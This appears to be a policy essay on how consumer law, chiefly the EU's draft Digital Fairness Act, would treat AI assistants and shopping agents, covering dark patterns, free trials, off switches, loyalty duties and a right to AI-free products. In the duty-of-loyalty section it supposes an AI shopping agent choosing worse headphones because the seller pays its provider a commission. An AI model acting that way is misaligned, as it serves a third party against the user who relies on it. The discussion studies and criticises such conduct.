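A rule that does not depend on consent applies whatever the user clicked, signed or overlooked. Under product safety law, for example, a shop may not sell a kettle with exposed wiring, even to a customer who agrees to take the risk. Consumer law has a few comparable rules, such as the EU's blacklist of unfair practices, but most of it protects people's decisions, so people still have to make them.

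The most important current proposal for changing this is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the Commission published on 11 November. The draft carries over the substance of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and adds a chapter on digital markets, with nearly twenty new obligations by the count of the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Some of them would protect people who do nothing, while others would work only if people act:

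| Provision | Effect | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 and its blacklist | Bans manipulative interfaces | Nothing |
| Rule on free trials | A trial becomes a paid plan only if the user confirms at the end | Nothing, unless they want to keep the service |
| Article 17 | Requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Finding and using the switch |
| Article 26, approval settings | Lets users decide which of an AI agent's purchases need their approval | Choosing a setting and checking purchases |
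| Article 26, conflicts of interest | Makes the agent disclose payments from sellers and ask before buying | Reading the disclosure and deciding |

### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already govern. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. This matters because many AI assistants are built into products that are not online platforms, such as word processors.

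According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the draft also adds ten dark patterns to the blacklist, which would then have 62 entries. The new entries include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

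A regulator who found one of these designs would not have to prove that it changed anyone's behaviour. In the American case against Amazon, both sides had prepared evidence about what shoppers understood when they saw the Prime buttons. Under the draft, a link like Amazon's "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery" might be unlawful without such evidence, if a court agreed that it presented refusal as the wrong choice.

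EU legislators could let the Commission add further dark patterns to the list itself, through a delegated act. At present only the legislators can add entries, and the process is slow. They passed the last set in early 2024, and it applied only from September 2026. However, the EU treaties let the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a company could argue that a new outright ban is essential.

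In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) want to give the Commission more power by letting it update the whole blacklist, including the entries on practices outside the digital world. They also draw attention to Article 29, which bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, including through interface design.

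Article 3(3) of the draft would also make it binding law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That is currently only the Commission's view in its guidance. A regulator challenging a practice that keeps people on a free app, such as an assistant, would then no longer have to argue that staying is a transactional decision, but it would still have to show that the practice caused them to stay.

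### Free trials and shopping agents

Under the subscription rules, users would get a reminder before a free trial ended and would start paying only if they expressly confirmed. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave their first reactions to the draft two days after it appeared. Busch, the law professor who has written about AI agents, finds this rule convincing but points out that it covers only free trials. A company could avoid it by charging €1 for the first month. The FTC's allegations about JustAnswer's cheap introductory offers suggest that this gap exists in practice.

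This would be a big change for AI assistants sold as separate subscriptions, because someone who forgot about a 30-day trial would lose the assistant and pay nothing. The effect is less clear if a company adds an assistant to a paid office suite, charges nothing extra until renewal and then raises the price, as Microsoft did in Britain. If the free months counted as a trial, a customer who did nothing would lose the assistant and presumably keep the old price. The company would argue that the customer had a paid subscription all along and was never on a free trial.

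Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at the firm William Fry, explains that people would have to choose a setting when they first used such an agent. They could ask to approve every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none, and they could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price, the seller's identity and other key information. People would keep all their consumer rights when using an agent, even if they had chosen to approve nothing. Article 26 does not cover financial services.

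These settings are still a form of advance consent, but the rule on conflicts of interest applies whatever setting the user chose. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for approval. Meta plans to fund its agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, so Muse would have to ask before each purchase that earned Meta money. An agent funded only by subscriptions could buy without asking, which would give companies a commercial reason to avoid commissions.

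Even with this rule, the user would not see any better offers that the agent passed over. If nearly every seller paid, the disclosure would appear so often that people might stop reading it. And Article 26 governs what an agent may buy, so it would not help an employee or a household that never wanted an agent.

### An off switch, but on by default

Article 17 relies on the user more than any other part of the draft. It covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI. Companies could leave these features on as long as users could switch them off.

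Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because people who answer consultations tend to have strong views and the figure excludes everyone who opposed action. Still, the Commission seems to have chosen the milder remedy against the wishes of many who wanted it to act.

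She compares the result to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. She expects the same to happen with dozens of new off switches. A company accused of manipulation could also defend itself by pointing to the switch, so she wants the final text to make clear that a feature can be unlawful even when users can turn it off.

A rule that assistants start switched off would also need to limit prompts to turn them on. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the American law professor Lauren Willis examined a 2010 rule that barred banks from charging overdraft fees on certain card payments unless customers had opted in. The banks wanted the fees, so they campaigned for customers to opt in, and many of those who paid the most in fees did. Willis concludes that a protective default holds only if companies have little reason or opportunity to talk people out of it. AI companies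 have strong reasons to get people using their assistants, and they control what appears on the screen.

### Testing the draft on two assistants

Suppose a messaging app has an assistant button that nobody can delete. The company describes it accurately, charges nothing and does not pester anyone to use it. The draft would do very little about this:

- The blacklist covers obstacles to refusing, but this app offers no refusal to obstruct. Nor does the company falsely suggest that there is only one option, because there really is only one.
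- The general ban requires deception, manipulation or distortion, and a plainly labelled button is hard to describe as any of these.
- Continued use would count as a decision, but a regulator still could not easily show that the button affected it.
- Article 17 might apply if the assistant was built to prolong conversations or rewarded people for chatting every day. But the company could let users turn off those rewards and keep the button.

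A company that hides an off switch four menus deep would be in more trouble than one that offers none, because the blacklist bans making refusal deliberately complicated. Present law has the same odd result, which gives companies a reason not to offer a switch. A company that removed an existing switch to escape the ban might breach Article 29, although it could argue that the draft never required the switch.

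The draft deals much better with repeated prompts. Suppose an email program asks whether to turn on its assistant, the user clicks "No", and it asks again every Monday. That looks like a repeated attempt to reverse a decision, which the draft would make unlawful even without proof of pressure. It would then no longer matter much whether the older ban on persistent solicitations covers pop-ups inside a program.

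Companies would probably test the limits of this rule. If the pop-up offers only "Yes" and "Not now", the company could say that the user has merely postponed the decision. That argument is weak, because leaving out the "No" button is itself a way of obstructing refusal. It would be harder to object to a company that asked about email summaries in January, drafting in February and scheduling in March, because each question concerns a new feature that the user has never refused, even if someone who wants no AI sees it as the same question each time. The Commission could address this by adding a blacklist entry that makes one refusal count for all of a product's AI features, much as Firefox's single switch does.

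### Fines and timing

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. For Microsoft that would be about $17 billion, based on its revenue in the year to June 2025, compared with the maximum of €10 million that Italy can impose by itself. This power also explains the choice of a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this a more important reason for the choice than making national laws more alike. The maximum fine for cases that national authorities handle together would not change.

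The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The introduction to *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which all the rules would be binding by 2030 at the latest. By then, most people in the EU will have received their first assistants under current law.

### Broad bans in Australia, a long list in India

Australia's government plans to add a ban on unfair trading practices to its consumer law. In the version the Treasury consulted on in November 2024, conduct is unfair if it unreasonably distorts or manipulates a consumer's economic decisions or behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, material detriment. The plan also includes specific rules on problems such as subscription traps.

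The new ban would cover conduct that manipulates people without misleading them, such as a cancellation process with 15 accurate but exhausting screens. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law does not cover such conduct. The ban would help less with a free assistant, because it requires detriment. The detriment need not be financial, so a loss of privacy might count, but the presence of an unwanted button probably would not. Requiring detriment has the advantage of protecting companies from cases about trivial annoyances.

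India has taken almost the opposite approach. Its *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns* (2023) list 13 practices and illustrate each with examples, several of which resemble complaints about AI assistants. "Nagging" includes constant requests with no way to decline. "Forced action" includes stopping customers from using something they have already paid for unless they pay more to upgrade. The section on billing for online software also mentions charging people for features they don't use.

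Read literally, that last example would prohibit almost every software bundle, with or without AI. The guidelines avoid this by stating that the examples are non-binding guidance. The Indian list therefore describes what annoys people well, but it is a less certain basis for a ruling. "Nagging" must also be aimed at a transaction and commercial gain, and a company promoting a free assistant would dispute both. In June 2025 the Indian authority responsible for the guidelines asked online platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months, an approach that relies heavily on the platforms' honesty.

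### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and trustees must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, the critics of consent, propose a similar duty for technology companies in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). A company that people trust with their data could not use that data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. It could not escape the duty by getting them to click "I agree".

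The duty of loyalty suits AI agents well. An agent that picks worse headphones because the seller pays a commission is clearly disloyal, and people can see that without studying the approval screen. The William Fry lawyers describe the draft Act's rule on conflicts of interest as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. The rule is rather mild, because the agent may still propose the worse headphones if it discloses the commission and the user approves. Traditional loyalty duties also allow a client to accept a conflict after full disclosure, so consent could easily return in this form unless legislators ruled it out.

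The duty is less useful for deciding whether to put an assistant into an email program at all. Users' interests differ, and a company can sincerely believe that an assistant serves most of them. A court would easily find a breach if an assistant existed only to collect data for advertising, but most assistants have other purposes too.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a more basic objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they cannot also be loyal to users if the business earns its money by exploiting users' attention or data. Defenders of the duty can correctly answer that directors must obey laws even when they reduce profits, including a law requiring loyalty to users, but judges would still have to decide how much profit a company must give up. Khan and Pozen also fear that a loyalty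 duty would distract from reforms of the business models.

### Making companies prove that customers understand

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), Willis proposes to judge companies by results. Regulators would require a company to show that enough of its customers understand the facts that matter, instead of prescribing what a notice must contain. Independent testers would question a sample of the company's customers. A company that failed could rewrite its notices, redesign its screens or simplify the product, as long as understanding improved.

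Suppose a regulator applied this to the renewal of an office suite that now includes an assistant. It might require 80% of renewing customers to know that the price has risen because of the assistant and that they can keep the old plan for less. Testers would ask 1,000 randomly chosen customers a week after renewal. If only 30% knew about the old plan, the company would fail, however carefully it had worded the renewal email. The easiest way to pass would be to ask every customer directly which plan they want.

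Companies already test which wording sells the most upgrades, and Willis's proposal would make them use the same skills to inform people. Regulators would also not have to write detailed rules that companies then work around. The draft Act's ban on specific dark patterns will always lag behind new designs, but a test of understanding applies however the confusion arose.

But someone has to choose the questions and the pass mark, and those choices would be contentious. Surveys are also expensive for a note-taking app with 20,000 subscribers, though a regulator could exempt small firms. For people who want no AI, the bigger problem is that a company could pass by withdrawing the old plan. Customers would then only have to understand the price, the assistant and the fact that they had no choice. Willis also suggests testing whether products suit the people who buy them. That would address this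 complaint more directly, because a company would struggle to show that a $30 assistant suits customers who have never opened it.

### A right to a version without AI

Legislators could instead give users the right to refuse the assistant and keep the rest of the product. This is the only one of these ideas aimed directly at assistants that users cannot remove. Its effect would depend on what the company had to provide.

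A right to an off switch would be fairly cheap for most companies to provide. The switch would have to stop the assistant from reading anything, keep it off after updates and not disable unrelated features. That would be enough for many people who object to an assistant on privacy grounds or because it gets in the way.

The right is harder to make useful for people who object to the price, because they would need a cheaper version. If the suite costs €12 a month with the assistant and €11.99 without it, the right is worth little more than the option to buy Windows without its media player. Requiring the company to set a lower price does not solve this. If a customer values a photo editor at €10 and its assistant at €2, a company that sells the bundle for €12 can sell the editor alone for €10, and the customer gains nothing by switching.

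A regulator could require the price difference to match what the assistant costs to run, but it would have to examine the company's accounts and re-examine them whenever computing costs changed. Consumer law usually avoids controlling prices, with good reason. A more modest rule would let existing subscribers keep their plan at the old price, and keep receiving security updates, for a fixed period of perhaps a year or two. That would limit the sudden price increases behind the Copilot cases without requiring the regulator to work out what an assistant is worth.

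Legislators would also have to define "without AI". Spam filters, spelling checkers and photo search have used machine learning for years, and few people want to lose them. Applying the right only to general-purpose assistants would solve much of the problem, although the right would still be hard to apply to some search engines. EU member states would have little room to create such a right by themselves, as under the present Directive.

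### The objections, and who makes them

Some of these ideas are much more open to the charge of paternalism than others. Banning fake notifications takes nothing away from anyone, since nobody wants to be deceived. Requiring assistants to be off by default disadvantages people who would have liked one but never turn it on, though less than banning assistants would.

The argument about innovation is strongest here too. Switching an assistant on for everybody helps people discover its uses, and developers learn from how they use it. Asking each user a single neutral question at the start would preserve much of this benefit. Fewer people would use the assistant, but some of those lost would be people who never wanted it.

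Compliance costs are harder to judge. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one values that time. But almost every consumer website and app would need checking, and many would need redesigning. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is short for this. Small firms would have to comply too, because a company's size would affect only the penalty.

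Companies are understandably worried by the vagueness of Article 10. If a designer makes the "Try AI" button purple and the "Skip" button grey, nobody can be sure whether that is manipulation until a court decides, and a large company that guesses wrong could face a very large fine. The 2005 Directive has had equally broad clauses for two decades without paralysing online business, and the blacklist should settle the most common cases. But the maximum fines are much higher now, so some companies may drop harmless designs to be safe.

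DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, went further and questioned the need for any new law. It told the Commission that an act would "merely duplicate existing regulations" because consumer, data protection and digital law already cover manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps. It also argued that broad principles adapt to new technology better than constant legislation.

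BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wanted more than the Commission has proposed. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) put the financial harm from unfair digital practices at at least €7.9 billion a year. BEUC asked for "fairness by design and by default" as part of the professional diligence that every business owes, and for a new definition of the average consumer that recognises how vulnerable anyone can be online. On a strong reading, fairness by default would require companies to justify switching an assistant on.

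EDRi (2026) asked for bans on hidden opt-outs and misleading consent screens. It also wanted companies to log their design decisions and run fairness tests. The logs could prove important, as Amazon's internal documents did in the FTC's case. Since the draft appeared, Domínguez de Olazábal has welcomed the blacklist but criticised how much the proposal leaves to users. The Commission presents this as an advantage. Its consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The newspaper also quotes critics who say the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

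Among academics, Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on keeping people engaged. Their policy brief for the DSA Observatory (2026) would make it a breach of professional diligence for a company to exploit the advantage that data and control of the interface give it over its users. Regulators could then challenge new tricks before anyone had listed them, but companies would face more uncertainty. Busch is more content with the draft, which he calls the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. He thinks it fills real gaps, including the one on shopping agents.

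The two sides disagree less about existing law than their rhetoric suggests. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that this law already often bans deceptive design, and the Commission's review found the current directives still useful but incomplete. Amazon's agreement to let EU customers leave Prime in two clicks supports the industry's argument, because the Commission obtained it under the 2005 Directive. But the agreement did not require other companies to shorten their cancellation processes.
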